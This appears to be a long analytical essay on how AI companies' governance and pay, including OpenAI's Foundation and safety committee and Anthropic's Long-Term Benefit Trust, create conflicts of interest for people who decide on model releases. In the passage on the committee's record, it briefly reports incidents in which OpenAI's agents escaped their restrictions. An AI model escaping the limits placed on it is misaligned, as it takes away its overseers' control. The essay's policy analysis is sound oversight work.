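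The former directors put more weight on Altman's conduct. Toner testified that the board acted on a pattern of behavior involving his honesty and resistance to oversight, according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (2026). Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman sometimes deceived her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman disputed this and said he believed he was honest.

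The events of November 2023 tested whether the board could enforce an unpopular decision. If the dispute was about candor, they did not test the case the 2019 rule was written for, in which profit and safety conflict, but staff and Microsoft would have had the same leverage in a dispute about safety. The board might still have won if it had given its reasons, lined up a successor the staff trusted, and spoken to Microsoft first.

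Executives' candor also matters because outside directors learn most of what they know from them. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Altman did not tell the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT, and directors worried that he was not disclosing possible conflicts of interest. Restricting the vote to directors without a stake can't help if executives never bring the decision to the board.

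### A charity that owns the company's stock

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalization, which changed who owned the company and on what terms. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. The Foundation also received 26 percent of the stock, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

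A director of the Foundation may own no shares, but the Foundation's own wealth consists largely of them. If a delay cut the share price by 4 percent, a director without stock would lose nothing, but the Foundation's $130 billion holding would fall by $5.2 billion. That is about a fifth of the $25 billion the Foundation has committed to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. A director who cares about those programs therefore has a reason to avoid the delay. The safety officer would have a similar reason if she had pledged most of her stock.

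The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares. The warrant rewards risk. Suppose a cautious plan is certain to multiply the share price by 9, while a risky plan has an even chance of multiplying it by 18 or reducing it to zero. Both plans multiply the price by 9 on average, so the Foundation's ordinary stock has the same expected value under either, $1.17 trillion. But the warrant pays nothing under the cautious plan and has an even chance of paying out under the risky one.

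OpenAI argues that this structure makes its mission and commercial success advance together, because the Foundation has more to spend when the company grows. The stake also strengthens the Foundation's control. Other shareholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes are proportional to shares, owners of about 90 percent of the stock outside the Foundation would have to agree.

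Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, accepts that the outcome is much better than OpenAI's first proposal, which would have left the nonprofit with no say over safety. But its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that the warrant could lead the Foundation to favor speed when the public needs caution. That concern is weaker for short delays, because a tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of 16.6 percent a year, and losing three months would raise that only to 16.9 percent. A pause of several years, or a decision to let a competitor go first, would threaten the warrant far more.

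The critics also object that the two boards consist of nearly the same people. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that two of them, the bank chief executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026, while OpenAI was considering a stock market listing. If these nine come to think mainly as company directors, the Foundation's power to replace the company's board means little, because they would have to replace themselves.

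The attorneys general of California and Delaware anticipated part of this problem. One of their 20 conditions for not opposing the recapitalization requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. The Foundation is itself a stockholder, so the condition appears to bar directors from approving a release to protect its $130 billion stake.

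This gives the attorneys general a condition to enforce if a director openly cites the share price as a reason for a decision. It does much less about motivated belief. A director who sincerely believes a model is safe, partly because a delay would be so expensive, can truthfully say that she considered only the mission. The condition also doesn't cover lobbying, where Not For Private Gain says commercial interests could conflict with the mission too. And the company's board decides which of its directors count as independent.

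### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation controls safety through a committee of its board. When OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors who led it (OpenAI, 2024). He was also the executive responsible for the company's commercial success.

The committee now has much more power. Under the conditions set by the attorneys general, it can require safety measures and halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. But a September 2024 document that apparently describes the committee's powers more fully is not public.

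The committee's chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, holds the post and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and government adviser, on the same terms. The separation rule applies only to the chair, so other members may sit on both boards. OpenAI's description of its structure doesn't list the committee's other members or their pay. Outsiders need both facts to tell whether members have a stake or depend on a large fee.

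Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Employees could receive equity for part of that time, but neither he nor the Foundation said when announcing his appointment whether he still has any. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent in the next year and 15 percent over three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The Foundation therefore chose someone who was already worried, and outsiders can compare his later statements with the views he held when he joined.

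The committee's record is hard to judge. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes this as OpenAI's decision, which leaves open whether the committee ordered it, supported it or only heard about it. Earlier that month, Kolter had not commented publicly on a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). Not For Private Gain had asked the attorneys general to require written records of the committee's reasoning for important decisions. Such records would let regulators check whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, and why.

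Part-time directors can't investigate a company of thousands of people alone. The critics want the committee to have full-time staff and outside experts, but it would still depend on employees to report problems. In October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the committee and two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute the accounts circulating about their conduct and warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak.

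They give one side of the dispute, but the danger they describe does not depend on who was right about the dismissals. If employees are unsure what they may safely say, the committee will hear about fewer problems, however independent its members are. The public may not notice this either, because, as Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

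## Letting a trust without a stake elect the board: Anthropic

The OpenAI Foundation chooses OpenAI's directors and owns about a quarter of the company. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, but its stock carries no claim on profits. Anthropic (2026) says that the trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors.

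### How the trustees choose directors

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it argued that ordinary company law pushes directors to put stockholders first, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Directors of a public benefit corporation may also weigh the public's interests, but the public can't hold them to it. Anthropic wanted a majority of its directors to answer to a body with no money at stake. It was thinking mainly of extreme events and did not expect trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions.

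The Trust's power comes from a single share of Class T stock, which lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) draws on the final prospectus of November 2026 and reports that this majority is four of seven seats, one of which requires additional approval. If someone outside the Trust has to give that approval, the trustees can freely fill only three seats, one short of a majority.

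The trust can have up to five trustees, each serving a renewable one-year term. Anthropic's board chose the original five after a year-long search, and trustees now appoint new ones by majority vote. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design the arrangement, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments and consider their views. Zinner's account of the final prospectus mentions only advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee, which would give the company less influence. But Anthropic mentioned consultation when it announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, so both duties may apply.

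Morley and colleagues present the short terms as a way to make trustees reassess one another often. Short terms can also make people cautious, because anyone who wants to stay has to please whoever decides on renewal. At Anthropic, the other trustees decide, and they hold no stock either. A trustee who annoys Anthropic's executives can stay if most of the other trustees approve.

The Class T share also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, says that under the charter in force before the listing, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to react but no veto. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says the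 Trust can block important decisions, but the trustees would probably have to do that through the directors they elect.

Suppose executives want to release a model that the trustees think is unsafe. The trustees can't order a delay, because Anthropic's registration statement denies them authority over daily management and strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can ask for the test results and advise the executives and the board to wait. Their right to information is broad, though the company may withhold some things, such as confidential customer data. If the board refuses to wait, the trustees can remove the directors they elected and appoint others who favor a delay, and the new majority can overrule or replace the chief executive.

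That takes time, and the trustees would have to find willing directors while the executives prepared the release. Like an independent panel, they would depend on reports from staff who hold stock.

### Pay for trustees and directors

A fixed cash fee gives a trustee no direct reason to oppose a delay. A large fee could make her anxious to keep her post, but the company could remove her only by persuading a majority of the other trustees.

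The directors' financial interests need closer attention than the trustees' because the directors vote on the company's decisions. Anthropic's 2023 announcement noted that companies often pay directors in stock to align their incentives with those of stockholders. If a director elected by the Trust receives stock, that director has the kind of stake that Anthropic kept from the trustees. The trustees could remove a director for openly putting the share price first, but they would find it much harder to detect that owning stock had biased a director's judgment.

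*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed the trust agreement and a document on directors' pay with its registration statement in October 2026. Anyone assessing the Trust should check both documents for whether trustees receive a fixed fee, who can change it, and whether directors receive cash or stock. Because of the listing, ordinary investment funds can now buy Anthropic shares, so a ban on equity should also specify whether a trustee may own such a fund.

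Even if the Trust's four directors own no stock, they serve on the board with Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who both own a great deal. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the co-founders own about 240 million ordinary shares each. At the offer price of $83, each holding is worth about $20 billion, and a 4 percent fall in the share price would cost each co-founder about $800 million.

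### The share classes after the listing

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and only two of them carry a claim on profits:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | Together, 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
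| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Class F, T and E stock all separate voting power from financial interest, but only the trustees, who vote Class T, have no financial stake in the company. The founders and employees who vote Class F and Class E own other shares, whose value rises and falls with the company's.

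The single Class F share lets the founders win any general vote, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose, even if every Class A share is voted against them. If a majority of the founders can't agree, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

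The Class F share is separate from the founders' wealth, so they would keep control even if they gave away far more than the 80 percent of their equity they have pledged. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei can also vote the shares of two charities under proxies the charities cannot revoke. One advantage for judgments about risk is that the founders don't need to keep a large stake to stay in charge.

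Amazon and Google owned 14.6 and 13.4 percent of Anthropic after the offering, but their Class N stock gives them no say in ordinary votes. They and other suppliers still have influence through their contracts. Google has agreed to provide up to $10 billion of further financing, subject to conditions that can include revenue targets, which Anthropic has blacked out in the public version of the agreement. A long delay that reduced revenue might therefore put some of this money at risk. Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to put pressure on Anthropic. But in OpenAI's 2023 crisis, Microsoft affected what the board was able to do without having a seat on it.

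### Who can overrule the trustees

The Trust has always had what Anthropic calls a failsafe. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority grew as the Trust gained power. Morley and colleagues say this provision protects stockholders against the trustees' actions. An earlier charter quoted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* includes a threshold of 85 percent of general voting power, excluding the Trust's own stock. This may be the rule Anthropic was describing.

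According to loops, the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 contained no such override. Converting the Trust's stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent, so loops concluded that any means of dismantling the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

The listing gave employees some say in corporate decisions. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described a plan for employee stock that would break ties on some corporate issues. The registration statement limits Class E stock to certain matters, which Popular AI summarizes as specified protections. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them.

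This gives the final decision to the people who would lose most from a long pause. Suppose the trustees elect directors who halt the training of new models for a year, and the share price falls by 40 percent. A founder with $20 billion of stock would lose $8 billion, and an employee with the average holding of $44 million would lose $17.6 million. The founders and employees could then decide together whether to overrule the trustees. The trustees would know this in advance and might settle for a weaker measure that nobody would bother to overrule.

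Requiring employees' support also protects the Trust, because the founders can't overrule it alone. Anthropic's employees may be more willing than most to accept a loss, since many of its early staff came from the AI safety community. But at OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the employees backed the chief executive against the board, even though they had no formal vote. At Anthropic, a similar revolt could succeed by vote, without anyone threatening to resign.

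An override is a legitimate safeguard, because trustees can make serious mistakes and a body that picks its own successors could drift from its mission with nobody able to correct it. Anthropic could keep the override and reduce the conflict by requiring someone without a stake, such as a court or a retired judge, to approve any use of it before it takes effect.

### Vacancies and Jay Kreps's departure

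The Trust has been slow to use its power. Anthropic expected it to gain the right in November 2024 to elect three of the company's then five directors. Its appointees became a majority only in April 2026, when it chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. That met the four-year deadline Anthropic had set in 2023, and careful searches take time. But while the trustees looked for candidates, people they had not chosen continued to run the company.

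The new majority lasted about a month, until Jay Kreps, a software executive whom the Trust had appointed in 2024, left the board in May 2026. A forum author, loops, presumes that he had a conflict of interest. Because this is a guess rather than Kreps's own explanation, his departure is weak evidence about the Trust's independence. If the guess is right, he did what a director with a serious conflict should do.

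The empty seat mattered more than his reason for leaving because it left the board with an even number of directors. As loops describes the board in early October, the Trust had elected three directors and stockholders had elected the other three. The chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter, so Dario Amodei might have decided an evenly split vote over a release. Whether his stock would have disqualified him depends partly on Delaware law on directors who own shares.

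The Trust had left the seat empty for more than four months by then. Its directors have a majority of one, so a single vacancy removes that majority. The Trust could keep a list of candidates who have already agreed to serve, or the charter could let the remaining Trust directors cast the missing vote until the Trust fills the seat.

The Trust also had vacancies. From August until late October, only three of its five seats were filled, so two trustees could appoint a new one. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs took one of the empty seats in October, and the other was still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

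### When a trustee takes a job at the company

One of those vacancies arose in August 2026, when Cuéllar left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Every later trustee knows that the company may one day offer them a job, though Cuéllar's move doesn't prove that such a prospect influenced him while he was a trustee.

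The prospect of a job can influence a trustee much as owning stock can. Suppose a trustee thinks a senior post at Anthropic would be worth $10 million to her over several years. She puts her chance of an offer at 10 percent if she stays on good terms with the executives, and at 2 percent if she forces a delay they oppose. Forcing the delay would therefore lower the job's expected value to her by 0.08 × $10,000,000 = $800,000, more than three times what the safety officer stands to lose. These figures are invented, and a trustee who doesn't want such a job would lose nothing. But outsiders can't check whether a trustee wants one, because records of share ownership don't show it.

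Moore and colleagues argue that distant incentives influence judgment less, so the incentive probably grows as the job becomes more definite. The risk would then be greatest in the weeks or months when a sitting trustee is negotiating with the company.

A cooling-off period would bar trustees from working for Anthropic for a set time after they leave. Any such rule the Trust had in August did not stop Cuéllar from moving straight to the company. Suppose a two-year wait halved the trustee's chances of an offer, to 5 percent if she pleased the executives and 1 percent if she did not. Her expected cost of forcing a delay would fall from $800,000 to $400,000. A lifetime ban would reduce that cost to zero for jobs at Anthropic, but she could still hope for a job at Amazon, Google or another company with a large stake in Anthropic.

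A longer ban would put off more candidates. It might hardly affect a former Federal Reserve chair such as Ben Bernanke, who became a trustee in July 2026, but a mid-career AI safety researcher would give up one of only a few major employers. The Trust is already short of AI safety researchers.

A rule about job negotiations would burden candidates less. It could require trustees to report any approach about a job immediately and take no part in the Trust's decisions until they had turned it down or resigned. This would cover the period when the conflict is clearest, but not a trustee's unspoken hopes of a job. Combined with a cooling-off period of a year or two, it would also make trustees' decisions more credible to outsiders.

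### Whether the Trust has enough power and expertise

Critics have long suspected that the Trust is powerless, partly because Anthropic kept the trust agreement private and outsiders couldn't tell how easily stockholders could undo it. Anthropic filed the agreement in October, which answered much of the complaint about secrecy and lets people debate what the documents allow.

The Trust can remove four of seven directors, which no outside investor can do and the founders can't do alone, so "powerless" is too strong. It will become more powerful if the founders leave and their Class F share disappears, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic then. For now, its power depends on filling every seat, on directors staying independent after their appointment, and on founders and employees choosing not to overrule it.

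That power has not yet been seriously tested. The director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), expects the test to come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic's training delay in November 2026 did not test the trustees' power, because the chief executive announced the delay himself and they had no one to overrule. A release that the founders want and the trustees oppose would be a better test.

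The same article reports experts' view that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. The trustees must ensure that the company balances profit and public benefit "responsibly", a standard so loose that even an honest trustee with no stake could accept almost any balance. Anthropic and groups of long-term stockholders can go to court to enforce the Trust's terms. Morley and colleagues mention no similar right for the public, so most of those best placed to challenge the trustees have a financial interest in the result.

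The criticism about expertise is better founded. Mowshowitz writes that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs a global health organization, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Bernanke is an economist and Stubbs is an astrophysicist. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, who had founded a research center on AI alignment, and Jason Matheny, head of the policy research institute RAND. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano left in April 2024 for a government post in AI safety, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

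Anthropic replies that it wants trustees with expertise in many areas. AI could disrupt economies and national security, and Bernanke and Fontaine know more about those subjects than most AI researchers do. Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs for following the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". Trustees use their power to choose directors, which requires judging people well at least as much as knowing how to test a model.

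But trustees have to recognize a dangerous decision before they can replace the directors who made it. A trustee who doesn't know which tests a company should have run may take a short, reassuring report at face value. Anthropic's registration statement puts AI safety first among the fields trustees are supposed to have expertise in.

To correct this, the trustees could give the vacant seat to an AI safety researcher who holds no Anthropic stock. They could also use their right to request company resources to hire technical advisers, who would work for the Trust and read the test results before the executives summarize them.

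## Paying safety staff without company stock

Employees who test Anthropic's models usually own company stock, unlike its trustees, who own none. A company could change this by giving no stock to the people who run evaluations or approve releases. No leading AI company appears to offer safety jobs on those terms. Banks have followed a related rule since 2009, and some outside groups that evaluate AI models publish their own rules on financial conflicts.

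### Salary, cash or a fund

Suppose the safety officer earns $400,000 a year in salary and another $500,000 in stock. If her company stops granting stock and pays only the salary, her stake stops growing, though she keeps the $6 million in stock she already has. The company saves money by cutting her pay by more than half.

The company could instead pay her the $500,000 in cash, which removes the same incentive without cutting her pay. A young company may have less cash to spare than stock, but few people sign off on releases. Paying 50 of them this way would cost $25 million a year, about 0.01 percent of the $232 billion in stock that Anthropic's employees held when it listed.

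A safety employee who receives no stock would give up the chance of a large gain. If the share price rose tenfold, a colleague's $500,000 grant would be worth $5 million, and her managers might raise her cash pay to keep up. Her pay would then depend on the share price, as it would if she held stock. A bonus tied to revenue would have a similar effect. To prevent this, the company could fix her pay, including any bonus, in dollars before each year begins.

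A diversified fund would let her share in the growth of the wider economy. Suppose she exchanges her $6 million in company stock for a fund that has 3 percent of its money in her company. If a delay cuts the company's share price by 4 percent, she loses $7,200 instead of $240,000. The fund protects her judgment less well when she is judging whether the whole industry should pause. If 30 percent of the fund is in AI and chip companies and their shares fall by 40 percent, she loses $720,000. A fund that excludes those companies would avoid most of that loss.

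The safety officer could undo any of these arrangements by buying the company's shares herself or through her husband, so the company also needs a rule on private investments. It could model this rule on *Editorial standards and ethics*, in which the AI news outlet Transformer bars its staff from owning shares in companies they cover, betting on those shares or owning AI funds, but allows broad index funds. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving bans its staff from trading in companies on a restricted list. At an AI company, a ban on all trading would stop the officer from selling stock she already has, so the rule should forbid buying and allow sales on dates fixed in advance.

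### Why employees can't easily do this themselves

In 2023 a safety researcher known online as TurnTrout was about to join Google DeepMind, which would pay him partly in Google stock over about four years. He wanted to make decisions about deployment without thinking about the share price. In *How should TurnTrout handle his DeepMind equity situation?*, he and another forum member look for a way to cancel out the stock. He had first thought of declining it, before he realized how much of his pay it was. They considered several alternatives:

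- He could sell the future shares now at a fixed price. But he might leave before they vested, and the buyer would want him to stay.
- He could borrow Google shares and sell them, which would earn him money if the price fell. If it rose sharply, he might not be able to afford to buy them back.
- He could buy the right to sell at a set price, and sell someone else the right to buy at the same price. This would lock in a price, but he would need new contracts whenever Google gave him more stock.
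- He could donate any gain above the stock's current value. He would still lose money if the price fell, and he might want the charity to have the gains.

TurnTrout was willing to pay 2 percent of the stock's value to get rid of the exposure. The other participant thought he would probably find a buyer for a custom contract at 10 percent, but that it would be very hard below 2 percent. On a $500,000 grant, 2 percent is $10,000 and 10 percent is $50,000.

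When his contract arrived, it mentioned that Google bans all employees from hedging Google stock, which means making trades that offset a change in its price. He expected this to rule out most of the workarounds. The ban is part of Google's policy against insider trading. Google could still guard against insider trading if it exchanged safety staff's shares on their behalf on a fixed schedule, so that nobody could choose a favorable moment.

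The other participant also argued for acting early, because TurnTrout might one day be among the people able to stop Google's AI research and would be easier to trust with that power if he had already given up his exposure to the stock. TurnTrout replied that he could adopt a costlier strategy if he became important. The experiments on timing support acting early, because by the time he became important, he might have spent years reading evidence while owning the stock.

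### The bank rule

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators wanted banks' risk staff to be able to challenge profitable business without losing pay. In April 2009, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, set out the principle that risk-control staff must be independent, have appropriate authority and receive pay that does not depend on the business areas they oversee. The Board also said that the chief executive and other managers should not primarily control the pay system.

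In September 2009 the Financial Stability Board added that employers should pay risk and compliance staff enough to attract qualified people, and should judge them mainly on how well they meet the objectives of their own function. Someone who checks mortgage lending could therefore earn a bonus for finding bad loans, but should not earn one for the volume of lending.

The European Union adopted the principle in its banking law. JD Supra's *Financial Sector Remuneration in the UK* traces Britain's bank pay rules partly to the April principles, and the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook includes the September standards as a defined term.

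The principle does not forbid risk staff from owning their bank's shares. In a large bank with many businesses, one lending desk may barely affect the share price. But an AI company may depend on a single family of models, so its stock is nearly a stake in the product its safety officer tests. An AI company that took the principle seriously would have to stop paying that officer in stock.

The evidence that such rules reduce risk is indirect. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli 2012) uses an index of how strong and independent risk management was at US bank holding companies, which are the parent companies of banks. An earlier version (Ellul and Yerramilli 2010) used hand-collected data on how the 74 largest listed companies organized their risk management. Companies that scored high in 2006 had less exposure to mortgage securities without government backing, and lower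 downside risk in 2007 and 2008. The later version also found that high scorers had fewer bad loans and better stock returns during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score predicted a lower risk of rare but very large losses, known as tail risk.

These results can't isolate the effect of pay. The index combines several features of a risk department, so a bank with a high score may be safer because of the department's authority rather than how it paid the staff. Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for how strongly the chief executive's pay depended on performance, but this doesn't separate out the effect of the risk staff's pay. A board that has become more cautious may also strengthen risk control and cut back risky lending at the same time. The researchers compared each bank with itself over time and adjusted for feedback between risk and controls, which makes this explanation less likely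 but can't rule it out.

### Deferred pay and pay for safety outcomes

A company can also award pay now and hand it over years later. Suppose the officer can't sell her stock for five years. If the share price falls by 4 percent after a delay and recovers within a year, the fall costs her nothing. She also has a reason to worry about accidents that happen before she can sell. But she keeps her stake for longer, and if the delay lets a competitor take the lead for good, she bears the full loss. Deferred cash isn't tied to the share price, and the company can withhold it if it learns that she concealed a problem.

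Employees may want more money if their pay is deferred, and competitors can undo the effect of the deferral. Hamilton (2009) reports the Financial Stability Board's concern about new employers who compensate bankers for the unpaid bonuses they leave behind. A banker who expects this has much less reason to care about losses that appear later. An AI researcher with several job offers could negotiate the same compensation.

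Paying for later safety outcomes gives little incentive because serious incidents are rare. Suppose the officer gets $300,000 if her company has no serious incident for three years. If an early release raises the yearly chance of a serious incident from 1 to 2 percent, her chance of getting the bonus falls from about 97 to 94 percent. That costs her about $9,000 on average, far less than the $240,000 she would lose on her stock from a delay. She could also protect the bonus by blocking every release, or by classifying a serious incident as minor.

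The company could reward accurate forecasts instead. Suppose she states a probability *p* that outsiders will break a model's safeguards within six months of release. Let *x* be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't, and let her bonus be:

$100,000 × [1 − (*p* − *x*)²]

If the officer believes the probability is 20 percent and reports that figure, she can expect $84,000. If she reports 5 percent instead, she can expect $81,750, so understating her estimate costs her $2,250. The formula does not correct motivated belief, because an officer who sincerely believes 5 percent expects to earn most by reporting 5 percent. The agents in Moore and colleagues' role-play also had a bonus for accuracy, but they were still biased. And if the officer blocks the release, nobody learns whether her forecast was right.

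Under the bank standards, the company could reward a safety employee for doing her own job well, such as finding flaws that an outside tester confirms. This would at least give her a reason to look for flaws, though she might report many trivial ones unless the tester also judges how serious they are.

### OpenAI's exit terms

Any pay that a company can cancel or freeze after someone leaves gives it power over what that person says. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had used vested equity, which staff had already earned, to gain this power. Its exit agreement barred former employees from ever criticizing the company, and from admitting that the agreement existed. Piper wrote, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that people who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of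 dollars.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, he resigned by April 18, 2024, because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. The equity he gave up was 85 percent of his family's net worth. He was still bound by a confidentiality agreement.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He also said he had not known about the provision, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. But OpenAI could still pressure former employees by excluding them from equity sales. Vox reported that after one of them refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI warned him in letters that he would "not be eligible to participate in future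 tender events". These are the organized sales in which holders could turn their equity into cash, so he might never be able to sell the equity he kept.

OpenAI's threat to cancel equity may have had an effect even though the company never cancelled anyone's. If everyone who fears losing money stays silent, the company never has to carry out the threat.

The agreement restrained speech without needing to change anyone's beliefs. A researcher could leave because she thought the company was reckless, sign to protect her savings, and never warn anyone. People who did not know about the agreement might then take her silence as a good sign. In August 2024, Kokotajlo said publicly that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on long-term risks had left within months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). That is one former employee's count, but a colleague who had signed the agreement might not have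 dared to share it.

Stock can discourage criticism even without a non-disparagement agreement. In the comments on TurnTrout's dialogue, a Google DeepMind employee wrote that the company had no such agreements. Another commenter replied that severe enough criticism might still lower the value of the equity. Staff who receive cash on time avoid both problems. If a company defers any pay, the contract should guarantee that criticism can't reduce it, delay it or limit the employee's right to sell it.

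### What evaluation groups publish

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) has the clearest rule. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. It also refuses work if payment depends on the result, though the companies it evaluates generally pay for the evaluations. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. If it pays staff in its own shares, they will have a financial stake in Apollo winning contracts from AI companies.

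METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether developers could lose control of their models, promises to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports, but leaves the details to a separate policy. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies.

Epoch AI, a research group that tests models and tracks AI progress, by contrast invests part of its own money in AI and chip stocks. According to its *Funders* page, this gives it more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most. That is a sensible way to fund research if AI grows quickly, but it gives the whole organization a financial stake in the industry, and *Funders* lists no limit on what individual staff may own.

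The published rules for the chair of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, rely on disclosure. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology required the chair to declare private interests that might conflict with the role, including those of close family. According to the register, the former chair's spouse had invested in companies outside the institute's work. Some officials must also sell their shares when they enter government.

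### Standing and recruitment

Staff without equity might lose standing among colleagues who have a lot of it. An officer with $6 million in stock is more persuasive when she warns of a risk, because she can tell colleagues that a delay will cost her money too. But the same stock makes her less persuasive when she says a model is safe. Without it, neither the warning nor the assurance looks self-serving. Formal authority can also replace some of the standing that comes from sharing the financial risk, because colleagues can't ignore an officer who can stop a release, though they may resent her. The bank principles require authority as well as independent pay.

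The objection about recruitment is stronger. If a company removes stock and pays nothing in its place, researchers can earn far more by building models than by testing them. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those of top AI labs and lists no equity among the benefits. METR has 25 technical staff, so some skilled people accept such terms. But an AI company would need to persuade people who could get stock by joining another team at the same company.

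Paying cash instead of stock would keep most of the expected pay, but people who think the share price will soar may still decline the job. Some of them would be a poor choice for the role because they care so much about the share price. Others may want the money for their families or to give away, and losing them could weaken the company's evaluations. The company could limit that loss by applying the rule only to people who run release evaluations or approve releases, and letting other safety researchers keep their stock. The board would need to decide which posts the rule covers, because managers could otherwise avoid it by changing an evaluator's job title.

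## Founders' pledges to give away their shares

Paying safety staff in cash does nothing about stock that people already own. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares. At the $83 offer price, those shares were worth $140 billion, or about $20 billion per founder. The founders have promised to give 80 percent of their shares, worth about $112 billion, to charity.

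*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company's registration statement calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom.

### From a promise to a finished gift

| Form of pledge | Who votes the shares | When exposure to the share price ends | If the donor has a change of mind |
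|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | The donor | When the donor sells or gives the shares | The donor keeps the shares |
| Contract with a charity | The donor, until the transfer | For the donor, on transfer; for the charity, when it sells | The charity can sue, or can release the donor |
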